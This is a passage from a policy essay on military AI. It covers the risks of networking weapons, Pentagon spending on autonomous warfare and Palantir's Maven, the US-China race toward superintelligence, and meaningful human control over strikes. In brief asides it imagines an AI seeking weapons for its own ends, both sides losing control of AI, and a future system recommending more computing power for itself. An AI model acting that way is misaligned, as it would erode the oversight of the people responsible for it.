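Suppose an army has ten weapon systems and an intruder has a 5 percent chance of getting into each one in a given year, independently of the others. These figures are invented.

| Arrangement | Chance per year that intruders control all ten |
|---|---|
| Ten separate systems | About 1 in 10 trillion |
| One network in which any entrance leads to everything | 40% |
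| The same network, with each entrance five times harder to break into | 10% |
| The original network, with internal barriers that stop nine in ten intruders | 5% |

Connecting weapons increases the damage one break-in can do, and stronger perimeter security does not fully make up for it. The first row understates the risk to separate systems, because weapons often share chips, software and suppliers, and one hidden flaw could give an attacker access to several of them. A network also has security advantages, because staff can monitor it centrally and update it quickly, whereas an isolated weapon may keep a known flaw for years.

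What an intruder could do depends on what the network carries. If it carries firing orders to automated weapons, an intruder might be able to use those weapons. Maven mostly carries information, but an intruder who altered its records could misdirect a strike without controlling any weapon. The American maps did not show the school in Minab, probably because of human error, but a deliberately altered record would have looked the same to the officers approving the strike.

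For now, poor connections and incompatible data formats make weapons harder to take over together. As AI removes some of this accidental protection, engineers will have to replace it with deliberate barriers. Even a complete break-in would give the intruder only one bloc's weapons, and an AI that wanted weapons for its own ends would face the same limit. An intrusion into nuclear command could be dangerous even without a launch, if the victim mistook it for the start of an attack.

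Dubber and Lazar recommend that power and water companies divide their networks into segments, keep manual overrides, and maintain backups that do not depend on computers. The same measures would suit weapons, but they have a military drawback. If a person has to confirm every unusual order that crosses between segments, an intruder cannot easily move through the whole network, but a commander with a genuine order also has to wait.

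## How military money shapes what is built

Armies will put internal barriers in their networks only if someone pays for the work and accepts the delays. In 2026 Pentagon leaders mainly wanted money to make more weapons and connect them faster. They asked Congress to raise the budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225.9 million to over $54 billion in a single year, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Signals New Autonomous Warfare Sub-Unified Command*. That is about 240 times as much. By early December, Congress had approved almost none of the increase.

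### From a threat to a supplier

Military spending often follows the same pattern. Officials name a threat, ask Congress for funding to counter it, and sign contracts if Congress agrees. When one contractor's software is used widely enough, it becomes the standard that other companies' products must work with. The military then depends on that contractor because switching would cost more than staying.

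Maven's stated purpose in 2017 was to deal with a backlog of drone video, at a time when China was investing heavily in AI. Google worked on the project until its employees protested, and Palantir later became the main software contractor. Palantir's 2024 contract for the Maven Smart System was worth up to $480 million over five years, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. Vincent (2026) reports in *Pentagon's nascent BOND program informed Feinberg's new 'Funding Palantir' memo* that the Pentagon has asked for more than $1.5 billion for fiscal 2027 alone to give more people access. He describes Maven as increasingly the backbone of the military's plans for command and control.

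Once every headquarters uses the same software, a company with a new drone or radar has to make it work with that software to sell many. Officers learn the program, write their procedures around it and store years of data in it. A competitor's product would have to be much better to justify changing programs, so the supplier can charge more. If testers find a serious flaw, commanders will be reluctant to turn the software off because they no longer have another way of doing the work.

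In August 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, signed a one-page memo titled "Funding Palantir." He told officials to provide up to $243.9 million for the company's services through March 2027 and to look for ways to fund more through the end of 2028. He did not specify the products or the accounts the money would come from. The stated purpose was to understand delays in making and maintaining munitions, so the memo does not show new spending on targeting. But one would expect a dependent customer to specify the company before the product, as Feinberg did. A Pentagon official told Vincent that such memos were routine for many companies, but declined to give another example.

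Suppliers can also influence which threats officials worry about next. Project Meridian is a Pentagon study of future warfare and the technology it will require. Two of its three co-directors are Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Palmer Luckey of the drone maker Anduril, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Their knowledge of the technology is a good reason to consult them, but they also have a financial interest in what the study concludes.

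The Pentagon can limit its dependence on a supplier by insisting on owning its data and on open interfaces that would let another company take over. It can also put heavy pressure on a supplier, as it did in its dispute with Anthropic. A common standard makes it easier for forces to share targets, but it also exposes more of them to one company's mistakes.

### The Strategic Computing Initiative

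A threat, a budget and a set of contracts do not guarantee that the technology will work. In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. Part of the stated threat was Japan, whose government had just started a national project to build intelligent computers. DARPA promised machines that could see, understand speech and reason. It also promised the Army a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and the Navy a battle-management system.

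Under the plan, faster chips would run better vision and reasoning programs, which would make the three military systems possible. Managers set dates for advances that nobody yet knew how to make. In 1985 the vehicle followed a road for about a kilometer at walking pace. Later it went faster, but shadows and changes in the light still caused errors. Programmers had to write specialists' rules into the reasoning programs one by one, and the programs worked only on narrow problems. In the late 1980s a new head of DARPA's computing office cut the AI work sharply.

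In their 2002 history of the program, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman concluded that it helped to develop parallel computers but never achieved machine intelligence. DARPA could pay engineers to build a truck and a faster computer, but machine intelligence depended on scientific discoveries that the agency could not schedule.

That lesson applies only partly to the present. Vision models, language models and cheap drones already exist, mostly because of commercial research, and much of what the Pentagon now wants is mass production and integration. Money is better at buying those, but still not reliably. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced the Replicator program, which was supposed to supply thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles within two years to keep pace with China. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, noted that its funding was uncertain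 and its details vague. By the August 2025 deadline, the military had reportedly received hundreds of the vehicles. Press reports blamed the shortfall on unreliable designs, slow manufacturing and difficulty finding software that could control many different drones together. MeriTalk describes the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group as effectively Replicator's successor.

### Requested, approved and spent

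The president requests money for the American military, Congress approves some amount, and the Pentagon spends it, often over several years. Headlines usually give the requested amount. The difference between the request and what Congress approves matters especially in fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, because the Pentagon placed much of its request in a reconciliation bill. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need, but Congress still has to pass the bill.

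| Program | Requested | Approved | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military AI, fiscal 2025 | $1.8 billion | No separate total | No public total |
| US autonomous systems, fiscal 2026 | $13.4 billion | $225.9 million for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group; no overall total | No public total |
| US autonomous systems, fiscal 2027 | About $54 billion | Stopgap funding only | No public total |
| US military AI and joint command and control, fiscal 2027 | $58.5 billion | Stopgap funding only | No public total |
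| Replicator, fiscal 2024 and 2025 | About $1 billion | At least $500 million | No public total |
| US mass drone production, sought in October 2026 | About $50 billion | None | None |
| Golden Dome | $17 billion for fiscal 2027 | About $24 billion in July 2025 | No public total |
| China, military AI | Not public | Not public | $1.6 to $2.7 billion a year (estimate from 2020 contracts) |
| European Union, defense research of all kinds | | About €7.3 billion for 2021 to 2027 | No separate total for AI |
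| Britain, autonomous systems | More than £4 billion promised in 2025 | No separate total | No public total |
| Ukraine, small piloted drones | | About $2.6 billion for 2025 | $4 to $4.5 billion in 2026 (estimate) |

Several of the American rows overlap, so adding them up would give a total that is far too large. DefenseScoop gives both the $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control and the $54 billion for autonomous systems, and some projects may be counted in both. Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026) gives almost $74 billion for a still wider category, drones and counter-drone systems together.

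In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked for a one-time investment of $50 billion to raise the stock of autonomous weapons from thousands to millions. This is probably largely the same money as the $53.6 billion drone request in the 2027 budget. Hegseth wanted his $50 billion through reconciliation, and Novelly (2026), in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*, reports that over $53 billion of the autonomous warfare group's request was to come by that route. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, treats the two requests as separate but cautions that the relation between them is unclear.

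Of the $53.6 billion, $16.9 billion, less than a third, would pay for unmanned systems. Another $14.4 billion would pay for defenses against other people's drones, and $13.5 billion for supplying forces under attack. "Collaborative autonomy," the category closest to swarm software, would get $4.5 billion, which is 8 percent of the total but 20 times the autonomous warfare group's entire 2026 budget.

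The foreign figures are less reliable. CSET derived the Chinese estimate from military purchasing records for part of 2020 and considered it similar to American spending at the time. The estimate is six years old and leaves out secret contracts, and a dollar buys more in China. Europe's totals rarely separate AI from other technology. Britain has also promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" that would connect sensors and weapons by 2027. The Ukrainian figure for 2026 is 8 to 9 million drones multiplied by $500 each. If it is roughly right, Ukraine made most of its small drones for less than a tenth of what the Pentagon requested. The American request covers larger and more expensive machines, but the comparison shows that budgets are a poor guide to numbers of weapons.

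### A command for autonomous weapons

In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programs under one four-star officer. He said the lesson of Ukraine was that no single type of drone wins a war, and that the side that adapts fastest has the advantage. The command would therefore put soldiers, engineers and companies in direct contact and give units near the front more control over purchases. A temporary team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command.

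Project Agincourt's leaders set their deadlines in a November 30 memo obtained by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They want to discuss the new command's buying powers with Congress by December 31, send the president a candidate for commander by January 7, and begin operating by October 1, 2027. A new unified command needs authorization from Congress. According to the memo, if Congress does not pass a law, the defense secretary can delegate whatever powers he already has.

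A command with its own general and career paths would ask for money every year. Inside Government Contracts told military contractors that it expected a smaller command, proposed earlier, to provide a lasting home for "requirements, operational doctrine, and sustained demand." A one-time purchase of drones ends on delivery, but an organization whose purpose is autonomous warfare will look for further uses for drones and defend its budget against other parts of the military.

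A single command for robots also has critics. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed its own version, a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command. Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, called the logic of that proposal well-intentioned but "likely to be counterproductive," according to Common Dreams. Carr expects many robots to become part of a soldier's personal equipment, which a distant headquarters would manage badly. The objection would apply to Hegseth's command too, though less strongly if units near the front get more control over purchases. Funding for Hegseth's command is also in doubt. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*, points out that the start-up funds depend on the same troubled reconciliation bill.

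The command's planned job is to develop, buy and supply weapons. Regional commanders would presumably still use most of them, so the command would not itself be a global automated targeting system. But one headquarters could demand that all new drones use compatible software, which would make the second step of the argument for such a system, the joining of the parts, more likely.

### What the midterm elections may change

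President Trump asked for a military budget of $1.5 trillion, including $350 billion through reconciliation. The reconciliation bill was in trouble well before Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (Mesa, 2026) traces the main obstacles to Republicans, who needed no Democratic votes to pass it. In July, House Republicans proposed only $60 billion for defense through reconciliation. The Senate held no vote on a budget framework before the election. Afterward, Senate Majority Leader John Thune still could not say he had the votes, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"*.

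In January the Democrats will take control of the reconciliation procedure. Demarest and Novelly (2026), in *Key Pentagon priorities in peril after Democratic sweep*, call reconciliation a long shot until then and impossible afterward. They quote the investment bank TD Cowen, which wrote that "Trump 'branded' projects are dead" and expects Congress to curb Golden Dome. McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, notes that Adam Smith, who is due to lead the House Armed Services Committee, has talked of a $1 trillion cap.

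A trillion-dollar defence budget would keep US military spending nearly level. The Straits Times' *Trump's US$1.5 trillion defence budget request set to be blocked by Democrats* (2026) describes the request as a 44 percent increase, which puts the previous year's budget at about $1.04 trillion. A person familiar with the Democrats' planning told the newspaper that the party still wants to pay for genuine modernization.

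Republican senators had already begun moving some of the money into the regular budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* adds $92 billion to the regular request for areas including munitions, drones, counter-drone technology and missile defense, but keeps the total close to the president's. The committee warns that "one-time infusions of cash alone" will not bring progress in any of these areas. The draft bill also cuts the $17 billion request for Golden Dome, according to *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026). The bill has not become law, and the stopgap funding that has kept the Pentagon running since October expires on December 11.

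The most likely outcome is that drone funding grows much less than Hegseth wanted, Golden Dome is scaled back, and Maven and similar software keep spreading because they cost comparatively little. Congress could cut the drone request by 90 percent and still leave the autonomous warfare group with more than 20 times its 2026 budget.

### Money for checking the weapons

Offices that test weapons or try to prevent civilian deaths have much smaller budgets, and several have shrunk since 2025. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent testing office from 94 government staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. The GAO warned about these staff cuts in its 2026 audit.

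The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, with about 30 employees, was supposed to help commanders avoid killing civilians and learn from their mistakes. Its subjects included what commanders need to know about the civilians and buildings near a target. In early 2025 Pentagon officials moved to close it, although a law required them to have such a center. The center was meant to reduce failures such as an intelligence map that leaves out a school, though nobody has shown that a stronger center would have prevented the attack on the school in Minab.

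Civilian AI safety also lost people. The US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested advanced models, had a budget of about $10 million in 2024. The next year the Trump administration dropped "safety" from its name and put more emphasis on innovation in its mission. Mass dismissals of recently hired federal employees in early 2025 threatened most of the government's AI workers, including those in AI safety, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

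The $300 million that Hegseth expected to save on testing is about half of 1 percent of the request for autonomous weapons. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the imbalance, because the armed services and individual weapons programs also pay for their own tests, but those testers work for the people who want the weapon to pass. The new command that the Senate committee proposed would have special testing powers and some power to buy, according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026). Testers close to the units could find faults sooner, as they have in Ukraine, but the same problem could arise, because the organization that wants to deploy a drone quickly would also judge whether it is ready.

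The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, objects in *The Business of Military AI* (Ayoub, 2026) that the Pentagon has spent tens of billions of dollars on new technology at "breakneck speed." It warns that military AI without oversight and safeguards could endanger lives and civil liberties. The criticism is as much about how the Pentagon spends as about the amount. Restoring the testing office would cost little compared with the weapons it tests.

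Adam Lackey (2026) makes the opposite complaint in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*. The president ordered government agencies to adopt AI quickly in June 2026, but Lackey found no dedicated money for the necessary software in the $87.6 billion emergency request that followed. Headquarters buy most of their software from the accounts that also pay for training and maintenance, and the Iran war had drained those accounts. New defense technology companies still receive less than 1 percent of the value of Pentagon contracts. Lackey discloses that he works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military.

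Both complaints can be correct. A government can request an enormous sum for drones while leaving headquarters short of money for software and cutting the staff who test both. The two critics would also agree on some points, since irregular funding makes careful testing harder. A program that must spend a one-time $50 billion before political support disappears has a strong reason to place orders before it has found the faults.

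### The case for spending

The main argument for this spending is deterrence. A government that expects to lose most of its invasion fleet may decide not to launch it. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, described a plan to delay a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by filling the Taiwan Strait with thousands of drones until other forces could arrive. Cheap weapons suit this plan because Taiwan and the United States could lose large numbers of them and keep fighting.

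Rivals are also building weapons, and China can probably make far more drones a year than the US Army buys. A country that refused to compete would have to rely on older weapons or on its rival's good intentions. If the United States refused, its allies would be even worse off, since many count on American supplies. Ukraine's experience strongly supports the case for competing, because the country has held off a larger army partly by using drones to make up for shortages of soldiers and artillery shells.

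Drones also keep soldiers away from danger. A robot that carries ammunition to the front can replace several people on one of the most dangerous journeys in the war. A leader who expects few casualties may be more willing to use force, but a government can hardly ask its soldiers to take avoidable risks to make war less attractive.

These reasons justify a great deal of spending on munitions, drones and defenses against drones, but not every part of a global automated targeting system. Deterring an invasion of Taiwan requires weapons that can recognize ships, not software that can find a chosen individual in any country. It also does not require a machine to approve attacks on people, except perhaps where jamming has cut off every operator. Budgets rarely make this distinction, because the same item for "autonomy" can pay for either kind of technology.

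### The argument against racing

The case for spending on drones changes when the goal is artificial general intelligence. Rendall and colleagues argue against a race between the United States and China to build it first, for three reasons. At most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. The race could start a war by putting automated systems in charge of more decisions and by making each side fear that the other is about to gain an overwhelming advantage. Both countries could also lose control of the technology, because developing AI without regard for safety is faster than making it safe.

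Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should get well ahead in AI, since a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on safety and then negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues object that the United States would have to reach superintelligence before China attacked to prevent it, then persuade or force China to accept American rules. It would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the current administration does. If spies can copy the leader's work, as other analysts suggest, the lead might not last long enough for that safety work.

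A calculation with invented numbers shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose that without a race the United States has a 50 percent chance of reaching superintelligence first, and whoever gets there has a 5 percent risk of losing control. If only the United States races, its chance of coming first rises to 70 percent, but the risk of losing control rises to 15 percent. Its chance of winning and staying in control goes from 47.5 to 59.5 percent. The US government should then race if it considers a Chinese victory as bad as human extinction, but not if it values that victory at more than about 55 on a scale where losing control is worth 0 and an American victory is worth 100.

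But China can respond by racing too. The American chance of coming first then returns to 50 percent, while the risk of losing control stays at 15 percent or rises. Both countries are worse off than if neither had raced, no matter how each views a victory by the other. This is why Rendall and colleagues put so much weight on whether the race has already begun.

They doubt that it has. China has not imposed the secrecy and technology controls that went with the race for nuclear weapons, and its public statements do not suggest a rush to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of a Chinese race almost entirely to people and organizations associated with the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have inside knowledge and profit from competitive policies. The American government has not behaved consistently,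 and has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China.

The evidence about China is the weakest part of the argument. A government racing in secret would say much the same things in public, so Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to what China says and does openly. Their conclusion is also only about superintelligence. China could have no interest in being the first to build superintelligence and still be preparing to fight with millions of drones. An American official can therefore accept the whole argument and keep buying drones, but cannot then cite China's drone program as proof that China is racing to superintelligence.

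They recommend that the two countries do safety research together whatever China intends, and even if the two governments agree on nothing else. Whichever country reaches superintelligence first would then have a better chance of controlling it. Joint research would cost little compared with an arms race. Its main danger is that some safety research also makes AI more capable, so the governments would have to choose what to share.

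### Lem's strategic computers

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem described such a race in his 1959 novel *The Investigation*, in a passage that Turchin and Denkenberger translate. One of Lem's characters predicts that after the nuclear arms race, when bombs can hardly get more powerful, only the commander's mind will be left to improve. Human brains cannot be upgraded, so each superpower will build a strategic computer. As in chess, a computer that looks ten moves ahead will beat one that looks nine, so neither side will ever be able to stop improving its machine.

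The computers then need more and more information about society and more influence over it. One might decide that the country needs more of a certain kind of steel and request loans to pay for it. If parliament debates the loans, the other side's computer may take the lead, so the character concludes that parliaments will lose their say. Each computer first demands to be enlarged, and people end up as pawns in an endless game between two machines. He thinks this game would be more destructive than nuclear war.

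Lem was right about the form of the argument. Officials do tell legislators that there is no time to debate because a rival is catching up, and the Agincourt memo shows one way around a parliament that does not act. But humans still make these requests, including the one to Congress for $54 billion, though staff may well have used AI to prepare some of the budget papers. Congress also resisted in 2026, leaving the largest military request in American history unapproved for months, mainly because members of the president's own party objected to the cost and the method.

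Lem's forecast would be closer to the truth if AI systems began producing both the threat assessments and the spending plans, and legislators could no longer check either. Palantir's software already helps the Pentagon understand why munitions are late, and Pentagon officials can reasonably act on what they learn. A later system might recommend expanding its own computing power, and that recommendation could be right, which would make it harder to refuse.

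### Military and commercial money

Lem also assumed that governments would build the machines. Turchin and Denkenberger noticed that companies were leading the race instead. The spending gap has since grown much wider, and military money accounts for very little of the progress in general-purpose AI. In early 2026 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together planned about $650 billion in capital spending for the year, most of it for data centers and their chips. That is 11 times the Pentagon's whole request for AI and joint command and control, including the part that Congress is unlikely to approve.

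Military money is far more important for the rest of a global automated targeting system. Hardly any civilian customer wants a missile interceptor, a program that matches targets with bombs, or a radio that works under heavy jamming, so these exist only because armed forces pay for them. Drones depend on both civilian and military spending. The consumer market made motors, batteries and cameras cheap, and military spending during the war in Ukraine paid for turning them into weapons. Software that recognizes faces or finds patterns in phone records also has many commercial and police uses, and would improve without military money.

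Cutting the drone budget would therefore do little to delay superintelligence, and a pause in training new AI models would not stop armies from putting existing software into more weapons. Turchin and Denkenberger expect the separation to break down if AI's military value becomes obvious. They argue that armed forces seldom pay for fundamental research but have taken up promising work and expanded it very quickly, as they did with nuclear physics, rockets and computers in the 1940s. A government could do the same with AI by taking over AI companies or becoming their most important customer.

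The military also affects commercial AI that it doesn't fund. Rendall and colleagues note that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the danger of falling behind rivals. An AI company can use that argument against safety rules even if it earns nearly all its money from office workers and programmers.

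## Human control over the decision to kill

More drones and faster targeting software mean more attacks for a person to approve. Armed forces usually describe that person's role in relation to a loop, the cycle of detecting something, deciding what to do and acting. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person approves each attack. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, it attacks without anyone approving or stopping it.

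The Patriot, an American air-defense system, can work in two of these ways. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that an operator must authorize every shot in semi-automatic mode, whereas in automatic mode the system fires unless the operator stops it. Hawley is a psychologist who worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, mostly for the US Army. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Phalanx, the Navy's Aegis system and the Harpy as other weapons that can attack without someone pulling a trigger for each shot.

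### What the labels leave out

The labels record whether a person can intervene, but a person who approves every strike may still lack the time, information or freedom to refuse. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) gives the extreme example of someone who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing else. That person is in the loop but has very little control. The officer who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's junior targets had slightly more information, but was under pressure from superiors who shouted for more names.

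Repetition also weakens judgment. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiotherapy machine that often stopped with unclear error messages. Its operators got used to pressing P to proceed, dozens or hundreds of times a day. When the machine actually malfunctioned, one operator kept restarting it and unknowingly delivered repeated overdoses.

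A person who supervises an automated weapon (on the loop) can have more control than a person who must approve each strike (in the loop). A ship's crew that switches on its Phalanx gun for ten minutes in an empty stretch of sea has a good idea of everything the gun might hit, while an officer who approves a thousand strikes from one-line summaries doesn't have a good idea of what those strikes might hit.

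### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British organization that helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" for what that officer lacks. Article 36 (2016) starts from two premises: that a machine should not use force without any human control, and that pressing a button because a computer suggests it, without understanding the situation, is not real control. It then proposes four requirements:

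- The technology behaves predictably, seldom fails, and makes sense to the people who use it.
- Its users have accurate information about the purpose of the attack, the weapon and the place where it will operate, including any civilians there.
- A person makes the judgment in time for it to matter, and can still intervene if the weapon operates for long.
- People are accountable for the result, including those who produce and maintain the weapon.

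Article 36 wants humans to control each individual attack. The laws of war require those who plan an attack to verify the target and weigh the expected harm to civilians, and Article 36 argues that only humans can apply these rules. If a government could call a month of drone strikes across a whole country one attack, a single approval would cover thousands of killings. The larger the area a weapon covers and the longer it operates, the harder it is to foresee what it will hit. A global automated targeting system would cover the whole world and might run for years.

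Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, warn that without a definition, "meaningful human control" could become a platitude that only seems to settle the matter. In their version, people make informed, conscious decisions to use a weapon, know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful, and are properly trained on a weapon designed and tested to be controllable. They set no minimum time for the decision, and they count it as meaningful control even when a fighter pilot, who may have only seconds to act, fires at an enemy plane that is out of sight, relying entirely on sensors and computers.

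Article 36 replies that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until governments say what control they require. That is a fair defense of "meaningful", but it leaves the definition to others. MINT Lab complains that people constantly invoke meaningful human control but hardly anyone says how to measure it. Its suggestions include a time budget for each review, a record of the reasons behind each recommendation, and feedback to operators when the system was wrong.

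The argument over wording reflects a disagreement about whether a weapon that obeyed the existing laws of war perfectly would still be unacceptable. Some supporters of human control see it as a way to make sure that armies follow those laws, so they could accept a machine that was good enough at following them. Others see it as a separate requirement because they believe a person ought to bear moral responsibility for a killing, and no improvement in accuracy would change their minds.

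Governments also disagree over the term "human control." Russia and the United States opposed it at the United Nations, the roboticist Noel Sharkey wrote in Scientific American. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment," the wording of its policy, which Sharkey fears could mean no control. The UN group's 2025 draft used a compromise, "context-appropriate human control and judgement." According to Article 36 (2025), it would limit the types of targets and the duration, area and scale of an operation.

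### How long a reviewer has

Suppose that 20 reviewers each work a ten-hour shift every day. Together they have 12,000 minutes.

| Proposed targets a day | Time for each target | Reviewers needed to give each one 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 minutes | 20 |
| 5,000 | 2 minutes 24 seconds | 100 |
| 10,000 | 72 seconds | 200 |
| 100,000 | About 7 seconds | 2,000 |

Officers of the 18th Airborne Corps hoped that advanced AI might let them process 5,000 targets a day. A reviewer with 12 minutes can look at older pictures of a building and ask a colleague about it, while one with seven seconds can see that a picture shows a vehicle but cannot find out who is inside. Sharkey claims that people who think for less than a minute overlook contradictory information and suppress their doubts. The fighter pilot suggests that the cutoff is not so exact, but at 10,000 targets a day reviewers would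 have little more than a minute to read each file and think about it.

Reviewing 100,000 targets a day at 12 minutes each would take 2,000 reviewers. The 2003 targeting cell had about that many people, and a Maven team of 20 matched its output. As the number of targets grows, an army cannot keep both a small staff and careful human review.

Software could reduce the load by sorting the proposals. If it marked 5 percent of 10,000 targets as doubtful, the reviewers would have 24 minutes for each of those 500. But the software would then determine which targets people reviewed, and nobody would see its mistakes among the other 9,500. Checking a random sample of those would at least show how common such mistakes were.

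No army has enough missiles for 100,000 strikes a day, but Ukraine already makes about 27,000 drones a day. If software replaced the pilots who still fly most of them, reviewers at a headquarters might be the only people left to judge each attack. A government with 20 such reviewers could truthfully say that a human approved every strike, even though in practice the software would be making the decisions.

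### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy justifies. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested for this bias in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from a picture whether an airplane belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they classified ten partly hidden planes, with seven or ten seconds for each.

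In most rounds, the researchers then gave participants advice, which they said came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answer. They randomly varied whether the adviser was well tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right. They estimated that people with the least familiarity with AI changed their answers after AI advice 19 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for those with middling familiarity and 22 percent for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI seems to make people trust it more than none or a lot does.

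But many participants had good reason to take advice and change their answers. They got an average of 2.65 of the five practice planes right, barely better than guessing.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the question, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent, counting trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

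The cadets also paid attention to testing, switching almost twice as often when the adviser was well tested. This is encouraging, but it does not prove military training made the difference, because the civilians took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and the cadets knew more about AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that people distrusted good advice far more often than they followed bad advice. The 45 percent figure is doubtful. They say they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of trials they report is about what one would expect for all the easier rounds with AI advice. If they counted all of those rounds, many of the "rejections" came from people whose first answer was already correct.

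Real targeting tools also differ from the adviser in these experiments, which was wrong about half the time. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more errors of this kind when the automation is consistently accurate, so they may check a better tool less carefully. The experimental adviser gave only an answer, while a language model can also give reasons and respond to objections. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, so researchers know very little about how experienced officers would treat a persuasive language model in wartime.

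### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The equipment that should have identified it as friendly had failed, probably because of a power fault, and the crew had no warning. As the plane descended, the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria for these missiles covered many types from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have.

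The battery's computer classified the plane as a missile coming straight at the crew, who had about a minute to decide and chose to fire. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew could not see the wider airspace because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed.

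Commanders then put the launchers on standby so they could check again before any shot. Soon afterward, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready," intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley believes the Patriot missile found no ballistic missile at the expected location and hit a US Navy F-18 instead. The commanders had added a human step, but the officer responsible for it either did not know or did not remember what the order would do.

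The Patriot's automatic mode came from an earlier system for defending the United States in a nuclear war, when almost anything coming in would be hostile. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board (2005) counted 41,000 allied flights in the Iraq war but only nine enemy missiles that threatened the areas the Patriots were defending, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. With about 60 batteries operating, there were millions of chances to mistake a friendly plane for an enemy, which is another example of the base-rate problem.

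The Patriots did their main job well, engaging all nine missiles with eight successes and one probable success. None of the missiles caused any damage. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force allowed the batteries to fire only with its specific permission. Hawley points out that getting permission often takes too long against a ballistic missile, so the rule effectively took the Patriot out of use. Iraq fired no more missiles at the batteries.

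In a 1992 paper, Hawley had warned the Army about relying too much on the automatic mode. He blames the accidents largely on poor preparation and says an inadequately trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice. But he doubts that even good training can solve the problem, because people are very bad at watching a reliable machine for long periods. An Army general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

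CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and concludes that organizations can use similar technology in very different ways. Training and procedures can introduce or reduce automation bias, though accidents remain possible either way.

### The case for more automation

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued since the 2000s that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not panic, get tired or want revenge. In a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, about a tenth of soldiers and Marines said they had mistreated civilians or damaged their property unnecessarily. A robot is also replaceable, so its makers can program it to wait when a soldier would shoot in self-defense. For example, an unmanned battery could have waited for the Tornado to change course.

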